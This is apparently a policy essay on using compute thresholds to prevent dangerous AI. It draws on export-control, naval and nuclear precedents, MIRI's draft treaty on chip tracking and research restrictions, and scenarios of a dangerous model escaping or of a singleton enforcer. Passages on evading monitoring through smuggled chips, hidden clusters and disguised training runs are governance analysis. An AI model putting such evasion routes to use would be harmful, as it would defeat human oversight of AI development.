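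In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then promised to give federal authorities future models before release, and that it planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. DW reported that Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

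In this case, discretion gave the government flexibility that a published line would not have. It acted three days after the release, on a concern about safeguards that no compute or capability threshold would have covered, and could reverse its decision in under three weeks. That speed would have been valuable if the danger had been real.

The suspension also shows why people want a line. Anthropic could not have known beforehand that its models would break the government's standard, because the government had not stated one. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. Officials cited national security both times, and without published criteria, nobody outside the government could check whether the earlier dispute had influenced the suspension. The problem would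 be worse under a singleton, because there might be nowhere to contest its claim that a rival had crossed a secret threshold.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a compromise in which the government publishes the categories of capability that trigger a review but keeps the detailed tests classified. A public compute or capability figure would serve as a screen, so that a developer could predict before a run finished whether officials would review the model. She also wants a deadline for the review, and if officials missed it, the model could go on sale. That default suits a reporting law, but an enforcer trying to prevent a rival would need the sale to stay barred if officials missed the deadline.

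An enforcer could use a compute threshold to choose which models to test for dangerous capabilities, rather than judge them by FLOP count alone. It would still miss any dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold, so it would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved. At 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would have to test every model that cost more than about $140,000 to train.

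## Have fixed technical limits held in other fields while economies grew?

Compute thresholds for AI are too new to show how a fixed technical limit fares over decades of economic growth. Governments have longer experience with limits on supercomputer exports, warships and nuclear material. In all three fields they restricted something they could measure and left most of the economy alone.

### Supercomputer exports

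For much of the Cold War, the United States and its allies controlled the sale of nearly all computers to communist countries. By the mid-1980s, factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and American officials gave up trying to control the smallest machines and concentrated on supercomputers, which only a few American and Japanese companies made. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to control about ten of the fastest models by name, and in 1991 they replaced the list with a numerical performance limit (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995, *Building on the Basics*).

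The threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a speed that officials calculated from a computer's design. Anyone exporting a faster machine needed a licence, and the buyer often had to accept safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance of the machine. The rules did not limit a buyer's wealth or the total computing power it could assemble from permitted machines.

The table shows how the threshold changed, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The figures from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan faced looser rules.

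| Date | Threshold in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, or about 1.9x a year. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rule. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete.

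Manufacturers pushed for the increases. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. Goodman and colleagues found that officials tended to put off reviews until such pressure built up, so outdated limits stayed in force. The 2002 increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium chip. A popular server with 32 Itanium processors came to exactly that figure.

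According to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. China allowed no checks on delivered machines until 1998. Even where inspectors could visit, they confirmed only where a computer was, not what it was calculating.

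Other buyers could get more power by linking computers together, and a congressional committee found that Chinese users were doing this with permitted machines. Federal agencies told GAO they had no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American machines past the limit, but with so few inspections, they would probably have missed such upgrades.

In April 2006 the government abandoned MTOPS. The formula credited cheap chips for simple multimedia operations, which overstated their value for scientific work by up to a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). It also failed to distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

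The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts trillions of high-precision operations a second and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector machines and 0.3 for others. The limit became 0.75 weighted teraflops, which permitted a vector machine of about 0.83 teraflops or a non-vector machine of 2.5. This was a better measure, but officials still based the limit partly on what buyers could already get. By then, some Chinese clusters of ordinary processors were among the world's 500 fastest computers.

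### The test for a viable threshold

The Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned *Building on the Basics* to find out whether any threshold still made sense. Goodman and colleagues answered with a test that uses two bounds. The lower bound is the most computing power a country of concern can get whatever the exporters do, either by building it or by buying machines too common to track. The upper bound is the least computing power needed for any of the dangerous uses that still lie above the lower bound. A threshold is viable only if

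lower bound < threshold < upper bound

Officials waste effort on machines they can't stop if they set the threshold too low, and let through what they meant to prevent if they set it too high. Once the machines they can't stop are powerful enough for every dangerous use, no viable threshold is left.

In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They considered features such as a machine's size, price, sales and ease of upgrading. They also assumed that exporters lost control of a model about two years after its launch. For the upper bound, they asked engineers and military users to name the smallest computer that could do each job. One group of weapons-research tasks began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting, began at about 10,000.

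A viable threshold therefore existed, but not for long. The lower bound was expected to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers in Russia and China and didn't announce an increase until July 1999. For military buyers it chose 2,000, which was already below the lower bound, and officials couldn't explain the choice to GAO.

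GAO also doubted the lower bound. It found no empirical evidence in the study that these machines were uncontrollable, and its own enquiries suggested that Russia and China could not readily buy anything above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. In 2000, GAO complained that no law or regulation defined "uncontrollable". The lack of a definition weakens the test, because what an enforcer can control depends partly on how much it will spend and how much intrusion people will accept. Officials under pressure from industry can therefore easily decide that the lower bound has risen.

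Dangerous uses also came to need less computing power as algorithms improved, and about two-thirds of the weapons-research programmes in the 1995 study could run adequately on clusters of uncontrollable machines. In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly difficult to name a use that was extremely important, that a country of concern would actually pursue, and that controls could severely delay.

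New uses that needed more computing power kept appearing, which helped to justify keeping a threshold even as it rose above what older uses required. This suited a government that wanted to stay ahead of its rivals, but each increase permanently ended the restriction on some older uses. The limit had never prevented the design of the simplest nuclear weapons, since a personal computer is enough for that.

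For AI, the lower bound is the largest training run that somebody could complete on chips the enforcer can't find or stop, and the upper bound is the smallest run that would produce a dangerous system. Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so without new controls the lower bound is probably at least 10^24. If the upper bound were 10^27, a figure invented for illustration, the bounds would be a factor of 1,000 apart, and that gap would close in about 4.6 years at the rates of progress in algorithms and chips used earlier. Nobody can yet measure the actual upper bound for AI, whereas Goodman and colleagues could ask engineers how much computing power a weapons design took because somebody had already done the work.

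### Warships under the Washington Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a naval treaty in Washington, partly to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. New capital ships could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the powers also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years.

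Aircraft carriers had separate tonnage totals. Smaller warships could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, the powers set no limit on how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines each could build. They also did not limit steelworks, merchant shipbuilding or national income.

Navies soon built cruisers up to the limit. The American Omaha class, which predated the treaty, displaced about 7,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. After 1922 no admiral wanted a cruiser weaker than the ones his rivals could build, so designers in every major navy aimed for 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. *Treaty Cruisers*, a 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article, credits the conference with creating this type of ship. In 1925, a New Zealand newspaper archived in Papers Past predicted a new race in vessels of 10,000 tons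 and less.

The powers responded in London in 1930 by capping total cruiser tonnage as well. The United States could have 180,000 tons of heavy cruisers, Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, with separate totals for light cruisers, which carried guns of no more than 6.1 inches. Japan then built the Mogami class, large ships that counted as light cruisers under the treaty because each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns. After leaving the treaties, Japan replaced these with ten 8-inch guns, which made the ships heavy cruisers.

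The limits also pushed designers toward aircraft carriers. Each power could convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers, which the U.S. Navy says encouraged some conversions instead of scrapping. Two of the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, had begun as a battlecruiser and a battleship. The treaty was strictest about battleships, but by the 1940s carriers had become more important. Carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not at first count toward the tonnage totals, and Japan designed the small carrier *Ryūjō* to exploit this exemption. The 1930 treaty ended the exemption and banned guns above 6.1 inches on such ships, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

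No inspectors weighed the ships, so each navy reported its own figures. Japan declared the Mogami class at 8,500 tons when the ships were much heavier. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit. The United States listed its converted carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons, although each displaced about 36,000. It justified the difference with a generous reading of a clause, written for existing battleships, that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Tonnage is much easier to define than training compute, yet navies still understated it.

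The system ended through withdrawal rather than cheating. Japan resented its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. In March 1936, only the United States, Britain and France signed the replacement, which dropped the limits on total tonnage. It lowered the limit on battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, but only if all five original powers signed by April 1937, according to Naval Gazing (2019). Not all of them did, so the limit went back to 16. Later that year, Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced over 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

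The limit on battleships had nevertheless held for about fourteen years, largely because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that is hard to hide. The treaty did not restrict industry in general, which then favoured the United States, the country with the most industry. It commissioned 17 large carriers of the Essex class before the end of the Second World War. Leaving wealth uncapped can strengthen an enforcer against a rival that breaks the limit if the enforcer has the largest economy, but it would help a rival whose economy is larger.

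### Nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or uranium that is rich in a rare form called U-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7% U-235. Most nuclear power stations use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, while bomb designers prefer about 90%. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets its members without nuclear weapons run large civil nuclear industries, as long as they renounce them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency plans these inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of U-235.

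In 2015 Iran accepted tighter limits in an agreement with the United States and five other powers. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. For ten years it would enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. In return the six powers lifted many sanctions, so Iran could sell more oil and grow richer while it kept to the limits.

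Iran's negotiating partners needed the stockpile cap as well as the enrichment limit because the first stages of enrichment take most of the work. By the standard formula, enriching uranium to 3.67% takes about 60% of the work needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to 20% takes about 90% of that work. A large stockpile of legally enriched uranium would therefore have given Iran a long head start. The permitted 300 kg contained only about 7.4 kg of U-235, less than a third of a significant quantity.

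The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. In 2016 Iran twice went slightly over a separate cap on heavy water, a material used in certain reactors, and corrected it both times. The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits openly in July 2019, when it passed both the stockpile cap and the 3.67% enrichment cap, and in 2021 it enriched uranium to 20% and then 60%. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium at 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and then the United States bombed its enrichment sites that month, and inspectors lost track of the material.

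Rich countries have mostly stayed within the limit. Japan has enriched uranium and separated plutonium for decades without making a weapon, which makes it the best-known latent nuclear state, meaning a country that could build a bomb fairly quickly. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it held in Britain and France. The nearly 9 tonnes in Japan amount to more than 1,000 significant quantities. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s but gave it up under American pressure. It joined the treaty in 1975, and its economy has grown more than tenfold since then.

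North Korea, one of the poorest countries in Asia, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A cap on national wealth would have restrained Japan and South Korea but missed North Korea. This is probably the best historical evidence for using bright-line thresholds instead, but it is weaker than it looks because Japan has American protection and little wish for a bomb, and inspectors might give only a short warning if it changed its mind. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and the world has so far survived each new nuclear state. If the first violator of a threshold could overthrow its enforcer, however, enforcement would have to succeed every time.

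### Why a bomb's needs stay nearly fixed

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some split other nuclei, and others escape through the surface of the metal. A small lump has a large surface relative to its volume, so too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. At the critical mass, each split causes on average one more. For a bare sphere, that mass is roughly 10 kg of plutonium or 50 kg of highly enriched uranium.

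Good design can reduce these amounts. A surrounding shell can reflect neutrons back into the metal, and explosives can squeeze the metal so that neutrons meet more nuclei on their way out. The critical mass falls with the square of the density:

critical mass ∝ 1 / density²

Doubling the density therefore cuts the critical mass to a quarter. But engineers can compress metal only so far, and they can't change how readily a nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. The first plutonium bomb, in 1945, used about 6 kg. The US Department of Energy has since said that 4 kg is enough, and researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, argued in 1995 that a skilled designer could manage with 1 kg. Even if 1 kg is enough, the requirement fell only sixfold in fifty years. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold in about 20 months.

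No known law of physics or mathematics fixes the compute a dangerous AI needs in this way. The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts, but we can't infer from that the minimum compute needed to train a machine. Each capability presumably has a minimum, but it would help an enforcer only if today's methods were already close to it, and continuing efficiency gains suggest they are not.

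Better technology has made nuclear limits harder to police, even though it has barely changed the amount of material a bomb needs. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 units of separation work. Iran's oldest centrifuges each do a little under one unit a year, but its newer IR-6 does several times as much, so a secret plant can now be much smaller. The 2015 agreement restricted work on newer centrifuges for this reason, which means that enforcing even the nuclear limit required some control over research.

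### What made some limits last longer

The table compares the three cases with a compute threshold for AI.

| | Supercomputers | Warships | Nuclear material | AI training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the measured quantity keep its meaning? | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Are the inputs scarce? | Only at first | Yes | Yes | Yes, for now |
| Do inspectors check? | Rarely | No | Yes | Not yet |
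| Will the parties enforce it? | Less each year | Not after 1934 | Sometimes | Unknown |

Scarcity and inspection help an enforcer notice a violation, but someone still has to act on it. IAEA inspectors could report each step as Iran raised its uranium enrichment from 3.67% to 60%, yet for years the other powers could not agree on a response that would stop it. The other naval powers knew two years in advance that Japan was leaving the treaty. In both cases the limit was still clear, and a sufficiently powerful enforcer might have enforced it. A singleton, which by definition has no equals, should be much less vulnerable to this failure than a treaty coalition.

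The supercomputer limit failed for a different reason. The United States remained willing to refuse licences, but each threshold it set soon covered ordinary machines and no longer kept older military uses out of reach. A more powerful enforcer could have blocked sales for longer, with a growing burden on people buying office computers, but it could not have stopped better algorithms from reducing the computing power each use needed. Limits on AI training compute have the same weakness. Unless the very lowest estimates are right, training efficiency is rising faster than the supercomputer threshold did, at 1.9x a year.

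## What else must an enforcer control to keep the line?

To enforce a limit on training compute, an enforcer has to know where the chips are and what they are running. It also has to slow the improvement of algorithms, or the limit will stop working within a few years. The most detailed plan for these controls is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025.

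The enforcer in the draft is a coalition led by the United States and China. Other countries can join, but the two governments form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A technical body under the council coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the limits.

### The limits on training

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show the coalition all its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, in effect those that existed before the treaty. The coalition could ask for checkpoints during the run and order a pause if the model looked worrying. Runs below 10^22 FLOP wouldn't need permission.

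A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the parameters of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from running the published models, but think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

Part of this depends on discretion rather than a bright line. Inspectors can refuse a run in the middle band on their own judgement, and the technical body can permit runs above 10^24 for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles or medicine.

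The thresholds are low because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It therefore set the ban a little below the training compute of strong 2025 models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. A training run at the ban's limit would cost about $1 million. The 10^22 FLOP threshold is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless.

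The institute also wanted to leave room for better algorithms, since it expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, but there isn't much. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP matches DeepSeek-R1's original run after about 15 months. A treaty that took two years would therefore permit models better than the ones the institute used as its reference point.

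Ease of enforcement is an argument for higher limits. The institute concedes that 100,000 chips on a run of 10^26 FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a run of 10^24, but it chose to give this difference little weight. A commenter on its explanation thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. If that estimate is right, every compute threshold in this debate is far too high. The commenter argued that nobody could practically enforce a limit as low as 10^20, so a plan should avoid needing one.

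### Finding the chips

The next table uses the draft's estimates of how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach its limits and when the coalition would have found and registered those clusters. The speeds are optimistic, so real runs would probably take longer.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
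| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

A large data centre could finish a forbidden training run in an afternoon, so the draft requires continuous monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares it to the one at a well-funded university lab.

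Owners would keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a monitored building and use it remotely. A large data centre could stay where it was. Countries would update their chip registers every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction, because somebody might repair them.

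Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips, each able to complete a forbidden run in under two weeks. An enforcer could register 95% of the world's chips and still fail if the rest belonged to people willing to break the rule.

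Inspectors also need to tell what the registered chips are doing. The draft lists cameras, power measurements and reruns of sample jobs, and requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't verify. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. One is a tamper-resistant counter that records how many operations a chip has done. It would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to reach enough chips. Software can already recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. The coalition would therefore depend on people stationed in data centres for the first several years.

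### Controlling chip production

New chips would soon make any register out of date, so the coalition would also monitor the factories. It would track each AI chip from manufacture to installation and halt production wherever it couldn't. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both governments, and sales of chips or equipment to countries outside the treaty would normally be refused.

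These controls look feasible because the chip industry is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print their finest features. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud access could enforce a halt even if some countries never joined.

One optional power goes much further than the draft's other chip rules, which monitor what people own. The Executive Council could limit the total number of AI chips that the world produces each year, allowing for replacements and "modest expansion". This is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the treaty and racing to superintelligence before anyone could intervene. The limit would apply even to chips used peacefully, so it would be a general cap on compute, and a severe one given how fast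 chip sales have been growing.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they think a training limit can't last without it. One reason is that research steadily reduces the hardware a dangerous training run needs. Suppose training a dangerous capability takes 16 H100s running for as long as a developer is willing to wait. If the hardware needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a single H100 is enough after 2.5 years. If it falls by a factor of 1.5, this takes 6.8 years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so at the faster rate an ordinary home computer would be enough one or two years after a single H100 is. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

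Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery after the treaty took effect could make its thresholds ineffective with little warning. An approach to AI other than today's neural networks might need so little compute that it would never reach the thresholds.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

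- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- distributed training that would work outside monitored sites, and ways of evading the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would decide which projects in these areas to ban and which to allow under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and industrial robots, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

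To enforce this, governments would interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. How intrusive this becomes depends on how many people they have to watch. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, around a million work for the most important hardware companies, and millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. Any large government could watch a few hundred people, but it would need something closer to a new police service to watch everyone who attends the conferences.

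In a gentler precedent, an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work after the Soviet Union collapsed. The draft suggests similar incentives for AI researchers who lose their jobs, but acknowledges that even a determined intelligence service might overlook a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary computers. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers will achieve much less.

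A critic can fairly call all this a cap on growth. Economies grow in the long run largely because people discover better ways of doing things, and general-purpose AI may be one of the most productive discoveries available. The ban would also prevent any explosive growth that depended on such AI.

The ban closes one route to growth but doesn't limit anyone's total wealth. A drug company could double its research budget every year and use existing AI models to spend it well. A narrow restriction also gives the enforcer more time than a broad one, because better algorithms and chips make forbidden projects affordable much faster than rising incomes do. If a strict treaty slowed algorithmic progress from 3x to 1.5x a year, as Rahman assumed, the 2.5 years in the example would become 6.8 years.

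I find this answer convincing for algorithms and much less so for chips.

Factories make smartphone chips with some of the same processes as AI chips, so a ban on better processes would also slow improvements in phones, cars and hospital scanners. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, but their own list makes that unlikely.

### Once a dangerous model exists

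The draft treaty leaves people free to use existing models, on the assumption that none of them is dangerous enough to need watching. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what happens if that assumption fails. Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates how easily they could reverse each one. He considers four reversible, including lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections, and six difficult to reverse, such as the spread of untracked chips. The other five are, in his view, almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new approaches to AI, and the creation, release or escape of a dangerous model.

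Once a dangerous model exists, limiting training is not enough, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The enforcer would also have to find clusters too small to matter under a training limit, and either detect forbidden tasks, such as designing a biological weapon, or verify that the clusters ran only approved models.

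Deleting the model wouldn't restore the earlier situation, because its developer couldn't prove that no copies remained. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training spreads many copies across different machines. Barnett concludes that it is far easier never to train such a model than to get rid of it afterward.

Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include a model that could cause a catastrophe itself, one that could substantially help to develop such a model, and one that somebody could modify to do either. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously meet this kind of standard. That view is harder to defend since OpenAI found in September 2026 that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, though Astra may still fall short of Barnett's definition. Because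 OpenAI has not published Astra's parameters, an enforcer could supervise the model at a limited number of data centres unless somebody stole it.

Barnett recommends some cheaper steps that governments could take now to keep a halt possible, such as requiring new chips to report their location, keeping chip-making equipment in few countries, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* advises against stopping at such measures, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. The disagreement is about urgency, since a government that eventually wanted the full treaty would need most of Barnett's measures too.

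### Who the controls would affect

The table compares the draft treaty with a general cap.

| Group | Draft treaty | General cap |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | No larger models; may sell existing ones | Limited size, whatever they sell |
| Chip makers | Tracked output, restricted research, perhaps a production limit | Limited output and revenue |
| Data centres | Registration and constant monitoring | Limited size |
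| University AI labs | Some research banned; larger clusters registered | Limited budgets and computers |
| Hospitals and drug companies | Free use of existing AI; approval for larger training runs | Limited growth |
| Farms, shops and builders | No direct restriction | Limited growth |
| Consumers | Keep their computers and today's AI | Limited income and wealth |

The treaty is narrower, but it reaches beyond companies that develop AI. Its definition of a covered cluster includes every supercomputer, so a weather service would need to admit inspectors even if it had never trained a language model. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also have large computers, and the draft offers them less intrusive checks, which other countries might not trust.

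*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, describes the ideal agreement as one that prevents the danger, lets countries verify compliance and doesn't cost very much. The draft lists the treaty's drawbacks, including the loss of useful future AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and the end of America's technological lead, but doesn't estimate the size of any of them, so we can't say how much cheaper the treaty would be than a mild general cap. A cap that held every economy to 3% growth might cost less in its first year than the collapse of investments that depend on better AI. Over several decades the treaty would probably cost less, because most of the economy could keep growing.

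Scher and colleagues also consider harsher and milder plans. Destroying existing chips and closing the supply chain could give the world a decade or more of warning before anyone rebuilt them, but people would lose the AI services they already use. Waiting until the danger is clearer would be less burdensome at first. Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and once they do, the enforcer must also monitor inference. They also doubt that better defences would be enough, since some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources to carry out than to stop.

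They acknowledge that a government could abuse powers to centralise chips and track researchers. They reply that a race to superintelligence might leave the most powerful technology in history under the control of one to ten people. This is a good reply if superintelligence is near. Someone who expects it to take fifty years would reasonably worry more about the new powers, which governments would have from the start.

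### Surveillance by a superintelligent enforcer

A superintelligent enforcer might need fewer physical controls. It might be able to read a developer's code and predict what the finished model would do, which human inspectors can't. It might also detect hidden computing clusters from small irregularities in sales records and power use. But if a home computer could eventually handle a dangerous training run, even this enforcer would need to know what people were doing at home.

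Bostrom considered that kind of world in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In one of his examples, anyone can build a nuclear weapon from simple materials. Preventing disaster there might require police who could stop almost anyone before they acted. Bostrom imagined everybody wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while software flagged suspicious behaviour to human officers. He was describing what such a world might need, and he recognised that the same system could serve a tyrant.

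Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, cited this proposal in a 2021 *Aeon* essay as an example of the extreme measures people may justify by appealing to an enormous future. The economist Bryan Caplan had argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make lasting totalitarianism more likely, partly because its subjects would have no freer country to compare with their own.

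Research restrictions intrude on several thousand specialists, but if they keep dangerous training confined to large clusters, nobody has to watch several billion homes. An enforcer that refuses to restrict research because it wants to protect liberty may later have to choose between universal surveillance and abandoning the line. But if the restrictions only delay the day when a home computer is enough for dangerous training, people may end up with both the restrictions and universal surveillance.

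A machine could at least watch without letting any person see the recordings, and delete whatever proved irrelevant. That would protect people from gossip and blackmail by officials, but not from the machine's decisions about what to treat as suspicious.

### The price of a line that moves

A superintelligence could also change the limits much faster than a legislature could. If it revised them every day, with another day's delay, it would need a safety margin of less than 2% even if efficiency improved 16x a year. If it could also measure where danger begins, it could permit runs almost as large as the dangerous ones and forbid very little harmless work.

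Lowering the limit as efficiency improves would create uncertainty for developers. If efficiency rose 16x a year, the limit would halve during a three-month run, so a run that began exactly at the limit would end at twice the limit. The enforcer could promise n years' notice of any change, but this would multiply the margin it needs by g^n, where g is the yearly gain in efficiency. One year's notice requires a margin of 16 at 16x a year, and a margin of 3 at 3x. To let developers plan, the enforcer therefore has to forbid some runs that aren't dangerous.

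Whoever can move the line also has power over people. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training limits, the size of a covered cluster and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The coalition must presume that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, and its members may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Changing a single limit could therefore expose a previously lawful laboratory to these measures.

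As a safeguard, the draft makes an emergency change lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Since the United States and China each have a veto, neither can keep a new restriction in place alone. A singleton has no equal partner that could refuse consent. Its designers could give an elected assembly the power to let each change lapse, but the assembly would need to see the evidence for the change. If that evidence explained how to build the forbidden system with less compute, the enforcer would have good reason to keep it secret, and the assembly would have to trust the enforcer's account of it.
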